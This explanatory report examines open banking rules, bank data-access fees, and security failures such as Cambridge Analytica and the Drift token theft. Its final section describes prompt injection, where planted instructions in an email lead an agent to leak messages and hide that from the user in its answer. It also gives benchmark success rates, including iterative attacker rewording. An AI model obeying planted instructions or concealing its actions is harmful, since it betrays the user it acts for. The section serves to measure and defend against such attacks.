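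Freshfields (2026) warned that banks' total exposure could be significant if regulators applied a similar split to AI agents, because agents can authorise many payments very quickly. It suggested that banks agree contracts with agent developers to share the risk. The law firm's clients include the institutions that would bear these losses, but its concern is reasonable because an agent that falls for a false invoice could repeat the mistake for every customer, whereas a person would make only one bad payment.

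Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* explains why the last row of the table has no clear answer. Payment law developed around a person who reviews and confirms each transaction. An agent with a standing instruction to "pay approved invoices" interprets that instruction every time it pays, so it is hard to say whether the owner authorised a particular payment.

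### Use, reliability and fraud

Open Banking Limited reported 40.16 million open banking payments in June 2026, including 7.73 million sweeping payments, and 18.81 million "user connections". The CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision* counted just over six million users in June 2022, so use has roughly tripled in four years. Payment Expert's *UK Open banking hits 16 million users with VRPs around the corner* (2025) reported that the number of payments grew by 53% in 2025.

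The number of open banking connections overstates the number of people using it, because someone who links accounts at three banking brands counts three times, according to The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026*. Open Banking Limited estimates that at least one in five British residents uses open banking regularly.

The banks' APIs handled 2.81 billion requests in June, or about 150 per connection, which is about five a day. Payments made up less than 2% of requests, so most of the traffic was apps reading accounts.

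Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats* gives an average availability of 99.79% for September 2026, weighted by how much apps use each function, and an average response time of 327 milliseconds. By the stricter unweighted measure, account data was unavailable for about 30 minutes that month at Lloyds and about 19 hours at Bank of Ireland. Open Banking Limited publishes these figures for each bank every month, which lets developers see whether a failure comes from their own software. No comparable public record exists for Slack's API or for the Android features that Google must open.

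Open Banking Limited also publishes fraud figures. *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) compares data from banks that handle more than 60% of open banking payments with figures for the wider payments industry.

| 2025 | Open banking | Wider industry |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments, as a share of all payments | 0.017% | 0.043% |
| Money lost, as a share of all money paid | 0.035% | 0.026% |
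| Average fraudulent payment | £785 | £266 |

An open banking payment was less than half as likely to be fraudulent as a payment in the industry as a whole, but each fraud took more money on average. Criminals took about £350 of every £1 million paid through open banking, compared with £260 across the industry. Delesalle and Davey suggested that people use open banking for larger transfers, such as investments, while the industry figure includes many small card purchases. The comparison therefore cannot show whether open banking is safer for a payment of the same size and purpose.

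Fraud rose from 0.012% of open banking payments in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.024% a year later, returning to roughly its mid-2024 level. More than two thirds of it involved trickery. The rate was 0.007% for variable recurring payments and 0.026% for single payments. The lower rate for recurring payments is mildly encouraging for agents with preset limits, but most of these payments so far only move money between a customer's own accounts, which gives criminals less to gain.

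### Whether customers switched banks

Open banking seems to have led people to add services to their existing accounts more than to switch banks. Britain's official switching service, which transfers a whole account with its regular payments, handled about a million switches in 2016 and has mostly handled between 0.7 million and 1.4 million a year since, many of them driven by banks' cash offers. Open banking connections grew by millions over the same period.

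The FCA reported in 2022 that the large banks' share of personal current accounts had fallen from about 68% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, while the share held by app-based banks such as Monzo and Starling had grown from about 1% to 8%. Most of this growth probably had causes other than open banking, since customers do not need it to open a Monzo account and many used the new account alongside their old one.

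*Predicting and Explaining Customer Data Sharing in the Open Banking* (2025) states, based on earlier work, that data sharing lowers switching costs and can reduce established banks' market share, but it measures neither effect. When the CMA issued its order, its *Open banking revolution moves closer* forecast average savings of £92 a year for most customers and £180 for overdraft users. That forecast covered a package of reforms, so open banking would account for only part of those savings even if customers achieved them.

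Sweeping could put more pressure on banks than switching does. If the owner keeps £20,000 in an account that pays no interest, an agent that moves it to savings at 3% would earn the company £600 a year. The bank would lose most of the deposit even though it kept the customer.

### What open banking did to fintech investment

The largest cross-country study is *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2025), by Tania Babina and seven co-authors. They collected open banking policies from around the world and found that 49 countries had adopted one. They compared the change in venture capital investment in financial technology firms after adoption with the change in countries that had not adopted a policy at the time. Investment rose by about half on average after adoption.

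The main difficulty is that governments choose when to adopt open banking. Babina and her co-authors found that countries where consumers trusted fintech firms were more likely to adopt it, and investors would probably favour those countries anyway. A government keen on fintech may also introduce tax breaks or trial schemes in the same year. Much of the adoption fell between 2018 and 2021, when fintech investment was booming almost everywhere. Comparing adopters with other countries accounts for a worldwide boom, but not for one that was stronger in the adopting countries.

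PSD2 helps with the first problem because EU members adopted it together, so no single government chose the date. It makes the second worse, since anything else that happened across Europe around 2018 would look like an effect of the directive. Investors may also have moved money from one country to another. If a fund backs a start-up in London instead of one in Singapore because of open banking, the study would record a gain in Britain even though total investment had not changed.

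In the same study's British data, consumers who used open banking gained access to financial advice and credit, and data sharing helped small companies form lending relationships with fintech firms. These customers added new relationships to their existing bank accounts, which fits the switching figures. The estimated 50% rise is a poor guide to AI agents because they already attract far more investment than fintech did, but there is reasonably good evidence that outside firms enter when they can get the data.

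### How sharing can leave borrowers worse off

*Open Banking: Credit Market Competition When Borrowers Own the Data* (2023), by Zhiguo He, Jing Huang and Jidong Zhou, models a bank and a fintech lender that compete for the same borrowers. Each runs its own test of whether an applicant will repay. The bank starts with better data and the fintech with better software. Competition is strongest when the two tests are about equally good.

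A fintech that gets the bank's data may become much better than the bank at judging which borrowers will repay. The bank then has reason to worry about every applicant it wins, because the fintech may have already turned that person down. It raises its rates or lends less, so the fintech no longer has to offer a low rate to beat it. Borrowers can choose whether to share their data, but lenders also draw conclusions from a refusal.

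An invented and simplified example shows how this can hurt everyone. In it, 100 people each want to borrow £1,000. Eighty always repay, and the other 20 each have a 25% chance of defaulting, in which case the lender loses the whole loan. Lenders have no other costs. Before data sharing, lenders can't tell the two groups apart, so competition pushes everyone's rate to 5.3%, which just covers the five expected defaults. With sharing, 60 of the safe borrowers release their data. The other 20 safe borrowers refuse because they value their privacy, and the risky borrowers refuse because the data would reveal that they are risky.

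| Borrowers | No sharing | One lender can interpret the data | Two lenders can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 safe, share | 5.3% | Just under 14.3% | Close to 0% |
| 20 safe, refuse | 5.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 20 risky, refuse | 5.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

All five of the borrowers expected to default are among the 40 who refuse to share their data, so a lender must charge that group 14.3% to break even. The fintech knows that the 60 who share are safe, but it only has to beat the bank's rate, so it can charge them just under 14.3%. Each sharer does slightly better than by refusing, yet all 100 borrowers pay more than before. If a second lender could interpret the data equally well, competition would bring the sharers' rate close to zero, and only those who refused would be worse off.

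The result depends on how many firms can make good use of the data, so the amount of data that moves is not enough to judge a sharing rule. Babina and her co-authors got more optimistic results from a model they fitted to data. In it, sharing always helps customers when firms use the data for advice. When firms use the data for lending, sharing brings in new competitors, but higher prices for costly borrowers and for people who value privacy offset part of the gain. Agents could strengthen the effect of refusing to share. If most companies let an agent send their full accounts with a loan application, a lender may become suspicious of a company that sends none.

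### Australia, the EU and the choices that mattered

Australia built a more ambitious system with much poorer results. Its Consumer Data Right was meant to cover banking first and then other industries. Bank customers have been able to share savings and credit card data with accredited firms since 1 July 2020, according to *Federated Learning for Open Banking* (2021). A review that the Australian Banking Association commissioned from Accenture in 2024 found that banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the system and only 0.31% of their customers had an active sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. If Australia has about 20 million adult bank customers, roughly 62,000 of them were sharing data, and the banks had spent about A$24,000 for each one.

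The banks wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to emphasise the cost. But the government also accepted that costs were too high and use too low, and in August 2024 it announced a simpler version of the scheme.

| | Britain | EU under PSD2 | Australia at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must share | All payment account providers; nine banks through one standard | All payment account providers | Four major banks first, then nearly all banks |
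| Who sets the API standard | A body the nine banks fund, under a trustee | No single body; several industry groups | A government body |
| Can outside firms start payments? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long consent lasts | 90 days, then the customer reconfirms | 90 days, later 180, then the customer logs in to the bank again | Up to 12 months |
| Can apps still log in as the customer? | Not without identifying themselves | Not without identifying themselves | Yes |

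Payments may explain the difference between Britain and Australia, because almost everyone has a tax or credit card bill to pay, while budgeting appeals to a minority of people. A common standard cannot explain it, because both countries had one, and neither can the length of consent, which was more generous in Australia. New Zealand offers some support for the payments explanation. More than 100,000 customers a month, about 2% of the population, were making open banking payments there by January (API Centre, 2026).

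Australian firms also had to meet demanding security conditions before they could receive any data, and screen scraping remained a legal and cheaper alternative, so many had little reason to apply. Britain placed its most expensive duty on the nine largest banks, most of which had millions of customers, while Australia extended it to small banks with few customers to spread the cost over. The three countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each choice contributed.

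The EU had no single standard, so banks' interfaces differed in functions and quality. Many developers pay a specialist firm to connect to all of them. In 2023 the European Commission proposed laws to replace PSD2. They would require dedicated interfaces, list the obstacles banks may not create and give customers a dashboard for withdrawing permissions. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) noted in July that the EU had reached a provisional agreement on the new laws.

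In November 2026, Canada named the Financial Data Exchange, an industry body, to set its technical standard for open banking, according to Sandle (2026), in *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority*. Canadians will be able to share their data first, and outside firms will be able to start payments later, the same order Australia followed.

### AI agents under the British rules

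As of the start of December 2026, Britain had no binding open banking rule specifically for AI agents. The existing rules apply to the activity, whether a person or a model directs it. A developer can become an authorised provider, or its agent can send requests through an existing one. In either case, a public regulator decides which firms may connect, unlike on Android.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out what the regulator expects from financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agent products may need authorisation from the day they launch, and others may come under regulation as they change. For example, a bookkeeping agent that only flags unpaid invoices could come under regulation if a software update lets it pay them.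 The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, arrange borrowing or invest at speed. In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the regulator also plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

HM Treasury has asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents. It also proposes a legal right for outside firms to set up variable recurring payments beyond sweeping, which would let the owner's agent pay the printer within a limit the owner agrees to once. A commercial scheme for such payments began in 2026, but banks can choose whether to join. Banks could also charge for these payments under the proposed right.

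Free access to account data may not last for every firm. HM Treasury wants to protect fintech firms that depend on it but is concerned that large companies could use free APIs on a very large scale. It may let the FCA decide when banks can charge a fair fee, and it suggested that a bank might require a contract from any firm whose requests exceed a high threshold. In the United States, banks have already tried to set their own fees. In 2025, EU negotiators were considering whether to exclude gatekeepers such as Google and Meta from a planned wider system for sharing financial data.

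The technical rules that accompanied PSD2 already limit agents that work around the clock. An account information provider may check an account at most four times in 24 hours unless the customer actively asks for the data or the bank agrees to more checks. The rules do not specify whether a request from an agent counts as the customer asking. If it does not, an agent waiting for a large payment could notice it six hours late, while the bank's own agent would know at once.

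## Bank data in the United States

Britain's regulators made the largest banks share account data for free. In the United States, customers have had a legal right to their data since 2010, but banks still decide by contract which apps may collect it. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank, has started to charge for access.

### From passwords to private contracts

American apps have read customers' bank accounts since the 1990s. Most use an aggregator, such as Plaid or Mastercard's Finicity, which connects to thousands of banks and serves many apps.

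Aggregators began with screen scraping. The customer typed a bank username and password into the app, and the aggregator stored them so its software could log in as the customer whenever it needed new data. Stripe (2025), a payments company with its own aggregation service, acknowledged that a bank cannot tell whether such a login comes from the customer, the customer's representative or a fraudster. Amazon made a similar complaint about Meta's Muse agent.

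Banks and aggregators gradually replaced passwords with APIs, under contracts called data access agreements. The customer logs in with the bank and chooses what to share, much as in Britain. About 114 million consumers now connect accounts through APIs that follow the Financial Data Exchange industry standard. Banks initially charged nothing, but according to Stripe the contracts typically let them introduce fees at any time. Screen scraping was still common in June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026).

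### Section 1033 and the 2024 rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires a bank to give customers, on request, the information it holds about the products they obtained from it. Congress left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, which finished its rule in October 2024.

The rule required banks to build an interface for outside developers and to supply enough information for an app to start a payment. Banks could not charge the customer or the app for this access. The app needed the customer's signed authorisation, which lasted at most a year, and could collect only the data its service reasonably required. Banks with less than $850 million in assets were exempt.

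The rule covered consumers' credit cards and everyday accounts, but not business accounts. If the company owner from the earlier examples banked in the United States, an agent could have used the rule to read the owner's personal card statement but not the company account used to pay the printer.

Banking groups sued in Kentucky on the day the CFPB finished the rule, arguing that it had exceeded its powers. By May 2025 the CFPB had new leadership and agreed that the rule was unlawful. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group, joined the case to defend the rule.

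JPMorgan then sent aggregators its proposed prices. On 29 July the CFPB changed course and asked the court to pause the case while it rewrote the rule. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggested that fintech companies' lobbying against the banks' fees may have helped change its mind. In August the CFPB asked for public comment on who may request data on a customer's behalf, whether banks may charge for access, and whether the rule did enough to protect security and privacy.

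On 29 October 2025 Judge Danny Reeves suspended the rule's deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing it during the rewrite. The largest banks would otherwise have had to comply by 30 June 2026. Orrick's *The CFPB's PFDR Rule Revisited* (2025) explains that Reeves thought the banks would probably win on three points: the CFPB had misread the word "consumer", had not considered the rule's combined effect on data security, and had set deadlines that applied whether or not industry standards were ready. He did not decide whether the CFPB could ban fees.

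### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The 2024 rule is still in the federal code, but the CFPB cannot enforce it. The CFPB and the fintech group both appealed, and on 30 March 2026 the appeals court put the appeals on hold until the CFPB finishes its new rule.

The CFPB considered issuing an interim rule without asking for comments first, but reports collected in Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* indicate that it returned to the ordinary process after receiving more funding. On 6 August it sent a proposed rule, whose text is not public, to the White House office that reviews major regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor reported in June that the CFPB intended to let banks charge for data requests beyond an initial free number.

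Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells data services to banks, reported that the proposal was still under review in October. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, but the CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by the start of December. Publication would start a comment period of about 60 days, and the CFPB would then have to write a final rule. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on the fees the final rule allows. A binding federal rule therefore seems unlikely before the middle of 2027.

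States could act sooner. Two matching bills in New York would ban access fees, cover small business accounts and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but both were still in committee in October. Even if they pass, banks could argue that federal banking law overrides a state ban on their fees. Consumer Finance Monitor noted that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might try to enforce the 2024 rule. But a judge has suspended the rule's deadlines, so they would first have to explain how a bank could violate it.

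### Whether an AI agent can be a "representative"

Section 1033 gives the right of data access to a "consumer", which the Act defines as the customer or the customer's "agent, trustee, or representative". Under the 2024 rule, any company that followed the authorisation procedure counted as a representative, so an AI developer could have qualified in the same way as a budgeting app.

Banks read the list more narrowly. They argue that "representative" must mean someone similar to an agent or trustee, such as a legal guardian, because agents and trustees often have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the other person's interests first. Stripe replied that Congress wrote "legal representative" elsewhere when it meant a fiduciary, and that "representative" would add nothing to the list if it covered only people like agents and trustees. Stripe also pointed out that large banks had not made this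 argument while the CFPB was writing the rule, and that, as far as it knew, their contracts with aggregators required no fiduciary duty.

Stripe's account of the banks' conduct gives reason to doubt how much the banks care about fiduciary duties, but it does not settle what Congress meant. Judge Reeves found the banks' reading of the law more persuasive at a preliminary stage, but he could still change his mind.

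Calling software an "AI agent" does not make it an "agent" under the statute. American law does not treat software as a person who can owe duties, so the developer would have to be the representative and the software its tool. The table applies each reading to four ways of requesting a person's bank data. No court has yet decided how Section 1033 applies to AI agents.

| Who requests the data | 2024 rule | Banks' reading |
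|---|---|---|
| A court-appointed guardian | Yes | Yes |
| A developer with the customer's signed authorisation | Yes | No |
| A developer that also accepts a fiduciary duty | Yes | Probably |
| The customer, using an agent on their own computer | Yes | Probably |

A developer that charges customers a subscription could probably accept a fiduciary duty. A developer that earns commission from lenders would find it harder, because the loan that pays the most commission may not be the best one for the customer. The issue might not arise for an agent on the customer's own computer, since the customer would be making the request. The Act requires the CFPB to promote "machine readable files" for consumers, which would suit such an agent, but a bank could satisfy a narrow version of that requirement with a file that the customer has to download by hand.

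### JPMorgan's figures

JPMorgan based its case for fees partly on a July 2025 internal memo in which a systems employee wrote that aggregators' requests were "massively taxing our systems", according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). The bank counted 1.89 billion requests from outside companies in June, of which customers initiated 13%, or about 246 million. The rest reportedly helped developers improve their products or prevent fraud. Plaid accounted for 57% of the activity.

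Some of the remaining traffic was probably wasteful, since developers have little reason to limit free requests. But a request made without the customer present can still serve the customer. An app that warns of an overdraft has to check the balance before the customer thinks to look, and an agent that matches payments to invoices overnight would make nearly all its requests while the customer is away. To show how much traffic customers did not want, JPMorgan would have needed to sort requests by the service they supported.

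The memo also reported that fraud claims were 69% higher on transactions linked to aggregators than on those made through traditional banking channels, according to *JPMorgan Says Fintech Middlemen 'Massively Taxing' Bank Systems*. Without the underlying rates, the size of the problem is unclear. A 69% rise from 1 claim in 100,000 payments would matter much less than the same rise from 1 in 1,000. The types of payment may also differ, since people use linked accounts to fund trading apps and crypto wallets, which attract fraudsters. Even if aggregators do cause more fraud, charging them for each balance check is a poor remedy, because making them pay for the fraud they cause would give them a stronger reason to prevent it.

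Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, wrote to shareholders that third parties should pay for access to customer data, use it only as the customer authorised, and be liable for the risks they create. Steve Boms, who heads a trade group for aggregators and fintech companies, called JPMorgan's proposed fees an "arbitrary and punitive tax on competitive offerings", according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*. The article reported that some of the fees would exceed what a company earned on the transaction.

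Plaid agreed in September 2025 to pay JPMorgan an undisclosed amount. JPMorgan later signed updated contracts with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya. Together the four aggregators make more than 95% of the requests the bank receives, and they reportedly negotiated its prices down, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out*.

### What a request would cost

Before the agreement, press reports estimated that the fees could cost Plaid $300 million a year. If Plaid made 57% of 1.89 billion requests every month, it would make about 12.9 billion a year, at about 2.3 cents each. If customers initiated 13% of Plaid's requests, as they did for aggregators overall, the cost would be about 18 cents per customer-initiated request.

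Stripe cited a public report of higher prices at one bank, which it did not name: $1.50 when a customer first authorises an app, 5 cents for a balance check or transaction lookup, and up to 20 cents for a payment-related request. At 5 cents a request, a year of traffic at Plaid's June level would cost about $646 million. The $300 million estimate therefore requires lower prices or fewer than half as many requests.

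The two prices give a rough idea of what an agent could cost, though Plaid pays neither. The British average of about 150 requests a month for each connection is a realistic level of use.

| How the app or agent uses one account | Requests a month | Cost at 2.3 cents | Cost at 5 cents | 10,000 accounts at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check a day | 30 | $0.69 | $1.50 | $15,000 |
| British average | 150 | $3.45 | $7.50 | $75,000 |
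| One check an hour | 720 | $16.56 | $36.00 | $360,000 |

A start-up with 10,000 accounts and the British level of use would owe $75,000 a month at the higher price, after $15,000 in authorisation fees. If it charged customers $5 a month, it would collect only $50,000 a month. A free budgeting app would collect nothing from customers to cover these fees.

A large firm with 10 million accounts would owe $75 million a month at the same price, or $7.50 per account, so a fixed charge per request doesn't favour large firms by itself. Large firms gain an advantage if they can negotiate a lower price. If the large firm paid 2.3 cents per request and the start-up paid 5, the large firm would pay about $4 less per account each month. It could also cover the fee with income from loans or cards, which the start-up may not sell.

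Most start-ups would buy access through an aggregator and benefit from its bargaining power. But they would also pay the aggregator's own charges, and they cannot see how much of the bank's fee it passes on. A bank's own assistant reads the same account without paying an outside company.

Developers could save money by checking accounts less often, but their agents would then detect payments late, as they can under Britain's limit on daily checks. Banks could reduce traffic without this delay by notifying agents of each transaction.

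The free allowance that the CFPB reportedly plans would shift the cost towards agents. Suppose each account gets 100 free requests a month and further requests cost 5 cents each. Access would then cost nothing for the app that checks daily, $2.50 a month for the average British user's app, and $31 a month for the hourly agent. An allowance that covers a budgeting app could therefore still leave a continuously running agent too expensive to sell.

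### Cost recovery or protection from rivals

Banks have a reasonable case for charging some fee for data access. They pay for servers, security staff and customer support, and these costs grow with traffic. Aggregators also charge apps for data that banks give them for free. In comments to the CFPB, banks argued that a fee would encourage companies to request only the data they need.

Stripe answered that banks built their APIs for their own purposes, have already recovered the cost through account fees, and incur no material extra cost from each request. The last claim is hard to accept in full when JPMorgan alone receives 1.89 billion requests a month. But a small cost per request would not justify whatever price the bank chooses. If every outside company paid 2.3 cents per request, JPMorgan would collect about $520 million a year. The bank has published figures on its traffic, but not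 on the cost of handling it.

The legal arguments over whether banks may charge for data access are evenly matched. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, noted that Section 1033 does not mention fees and that Congress has expressly banned fees in other laws. Stripe noted that Congress expressly allowed credit reporting agencies to charge for some disclosures, so it could have done the same here. Stripe also argued that fees would turn a right to data "upon request" into a right "upon payment". Judge Reeves did not decide which side was right.

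Banks also have a commercial reason to charge more than their costs. They earn a fee when a customer pays by card, but little when an app moves money directly from the account. Suppose a bank earns $1.50 on a $100 card payment and nothing on a direct payment by an agent. It then charges 20 cents for each direct payment, and 200 out of 1,000 payments move back to cards.

| What happens to 1,000 agent payments | Access fees | Card income | Total |
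|---|---|---|---|
| No access fee | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20-cent fee, nobody changes | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| 20-cent fee, 200 move to cards | $160 | $300 | $460 |
| Fee so high that all move to cards | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The bank in this example earns the most by setting a fee that nobody pays. It would have to return some card income to customers as rewards, which would reduce the gain. Customers might also leave, as in the earlier example of a business software supplier, but moving a bank account is troublesome and few people do it.

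The reported price list is consistent with this motive but does not prove it. A payment-related request probably needs little more computing than a balance check, yet it could cost four times as much. The bank may be covering fraud risk, or it may be charging more where the app competes with its cards. To distinguish these explanations, a regulator could compare the price with the bank's cost and fraud losses for each type of request.

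Most of the public arguments come from companies with money at stake. The Financial Technology Association's *Joint Trades Open Banking Letter to President Trump* (2025) described data access fees as protecting big banks' competitive advantage, but the association's members pay less if access is free. Some venture capitalists have warned that fees would crush start-ups, but they own shares in those start-ups, so their warnings are better evidence of harm to investors than to customers. Banks have just as strong a financial interest. Consumer groups have less to gain, and they disagreed with each other. Orrick reported that Consumer Reports wanted to keep the ban on fees, while the Center for Responsible Lending wanted banks and aggregators to share the cost fairly.

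The contracts can also be read in two ways. The American Bankers Association has argued that data sharing grew without a federal rule, and Plaid's agreement suggests that at least one large aggregator could tolerate JPMorgan's final price. But Stripe called such agreements "short-term lifelines accepted out of necessity", and Plaid could hardly serve its apps without the largest American bank, so its signature is weak evidence that the price was fair. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) quoted an analyst who expected the deal to make other banks and aggregators more willing to accept fees.

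Aggregators have some bargaining power because they can return to screen scraping if API fees become too high. Banks want the CFPB to ban or strictly limit scraping. Fintech companies would accept an end to it only where a secure API is available. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would instead stop banks from blocking scraping unless the customer opts out. Sharing passwords for scraping is dangerous, but banning it without limiting API fees would remove the main alternative to paying whatever the bank asks.

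## Security risks of open and closed access

Slack, Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan all gave security as a reason to limit outside access to their data or systems. Two large failures lend that reason some support. Facebook's early app interface let a quiz collect data about millions of people who had never taken the quiz, and in 2025 thieves used access tokens from a chat tool to copy data from hundreds of Salesforce customers. Leaving data with a few large firms is also risky, but less of that risk has been quantified.

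### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

From 2010, a Facebook app could ask the person installing it for data about their friends, including likes, birthdays and home towns. Facebook did not ask the friends, who could block this in their settings only if they knew the option existed.

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, used this permission in a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that the quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for US Republican candidates.

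Facebook's terms banned developers from selling or passing on the data, but the company did little to check whether they complied. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later alleged that Facebook gave developers access without screening them and often enforced its rules according to whether it profited from the developer.

Facebook began closing this access in April 2014. New apps could no longer collect most data about friends, and Facebook began reviewing requests for sensitive permissions. Existing apps, including Kogan's quiz, kept their old access for another year, even though Facebook's reviewers had refused the quiz's request for wider permissions. In December 2015, after a newspaper report, Facebook removed the quiz and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not verify the deletion. When newspapers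 reported in March 2018 that the data still existed, Facebook restricted its APIs for events, groups and pages, and blocked apps from accessing the data of anyone who had not used them for three months. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

The size of the Cambridge Analytica data exposure is well documented, but its effect on voters is not. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods and widely available technology.

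Facebook also closed access for commercial reasons. In January 2013, Mark Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine, a video app owned by Twitter, according to internal emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018. The committee's chairman concluded that some companies, including Airbnb and Netflix, kept special access to friends' data after 2015. Facebook called the selection of emails misleading. A rule against consenting on a friend's behalf would have stopped Kogan's quiz while still letting Vine's users share their own data.

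### The Drift breach

Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft, talks to visitors on a company's website and records sales leads in the company's Salesforce account. To allow this, each company gives Drift an access token. Attackers stole these tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. A stolen token gives lasting access without a password or a second login check, as Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains.

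The thieves were looking for ways into other systems. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of Salesforce customer orgs hit in clever attack* lists passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, among their targets. If an employee had pasted a password into a customer record, the thieves could use it to enter a second system.

CyberScoop reported that Google's Austin Larsen counted "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". The count doesn't measure what each one lost to the thieves.

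Salesforce reviews the security of apps before listing them in its store, and it had listed Drift. But Salesloft, Drift's developer, later found that intruders had accessed its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June, and had then reached the cloud systems that held the tokens. A review before listing, such as Salesforce's or the one for Slack's Marketplace, cannot detect a break-in at the developer months later.

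Salesloft revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, and Salesforce then disabled all of its integrations with Salesloft's products, according to Field Effect, a security company. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also accessed a limited number of Google Workspace accounts through Drift's email tool. Salesforce restored the other Salesloft products in September but left Drift disconnected, while keeping its API open to all other suppliers.

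A ban on stored copies, like the one Slack imposed on Glean, would not have stopped this theft, because the thieves took the data through the live interface. Limiting where a token worked was more useful. Okta, which sells login software, reported that the thieves failed to use its Drift token because Okta accepted it only from approved internet addresses.

### How often hidden instructions mislead agents

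In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives both the user's request and the content as text, and it can mistake the planted instructions for the user's. Suppose the company owner from the earlier examples asks an agent to summarise the inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to send out internal messages. The agent might follow them, using permissions the owner gave it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user.

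The platforms' own agents are also exposed to prompt injection. Gemini reads the same emails in Gmail as an outside agent would, so the risk justifies excluding outside agents only if they are more vulnerable to it.

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound because the attackers could see the agent's earlier conversation, which real attackers rarely can.

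Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, turned successful attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic published the September results. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Perplexity, collected more than 32,000 planted instructions from live websites. They tested 1,024 tasks with the instructions' original wording, then let an automated attacker revise the wording after each failure.

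| Test | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | About 272,000 attempts in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | 15 tries at a task | 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 9.2% for the best rival, 24% to 53% for most others |
| Chen and colleagues, original wording | One try at a task | 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks |
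| Chen and colleagues, revised wording | Up to 64 tries at a task | 31% to 95% of tasks |
| Anthropic, browser agent with safeguards | 10 tries in each of 110 scenarios | 0% for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Anthropic, coding agent with safeguards | 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios, by an attacker trained on them | 12.8% of tries for Claude Fable 5.1 |

The results differ so much mainly because the attackers put in different amounts of effort. The original wording from live websites resembles a mass email to strangers. The revised attacks are closer to what a determined thief might do to a company with money to steal, though few thieves could test an agent 64 times without being noticed.

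Low success rates still matter for attacks sent in bulk. In the September benchmark, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, an email sent to 1,000 inboxes would mislead one agent on average.

Anthropic has an interest in figures that favour its models, although Gray Swan ran the benchmark. Scores also go out of date. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate within 15 tries. The figure was 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and Anthropic changed the test conditions.

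Smaller developers may run a higher risk because they often choose cheaper models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes many small or older models, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average, with rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a Gemini Flash-Lite model. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs but often followed the planted instructions as well, so a completed task doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack.

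Better models are only part of the defence against planted instructions. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction in Chen and colleagues' tests, the same model recognised the attack when asked separately to look for one. Anthropic adds two safeguards outside the model, one that scans incoming content and another that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that with both, the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 5 fell from 3.7% to zero. The article also notes OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

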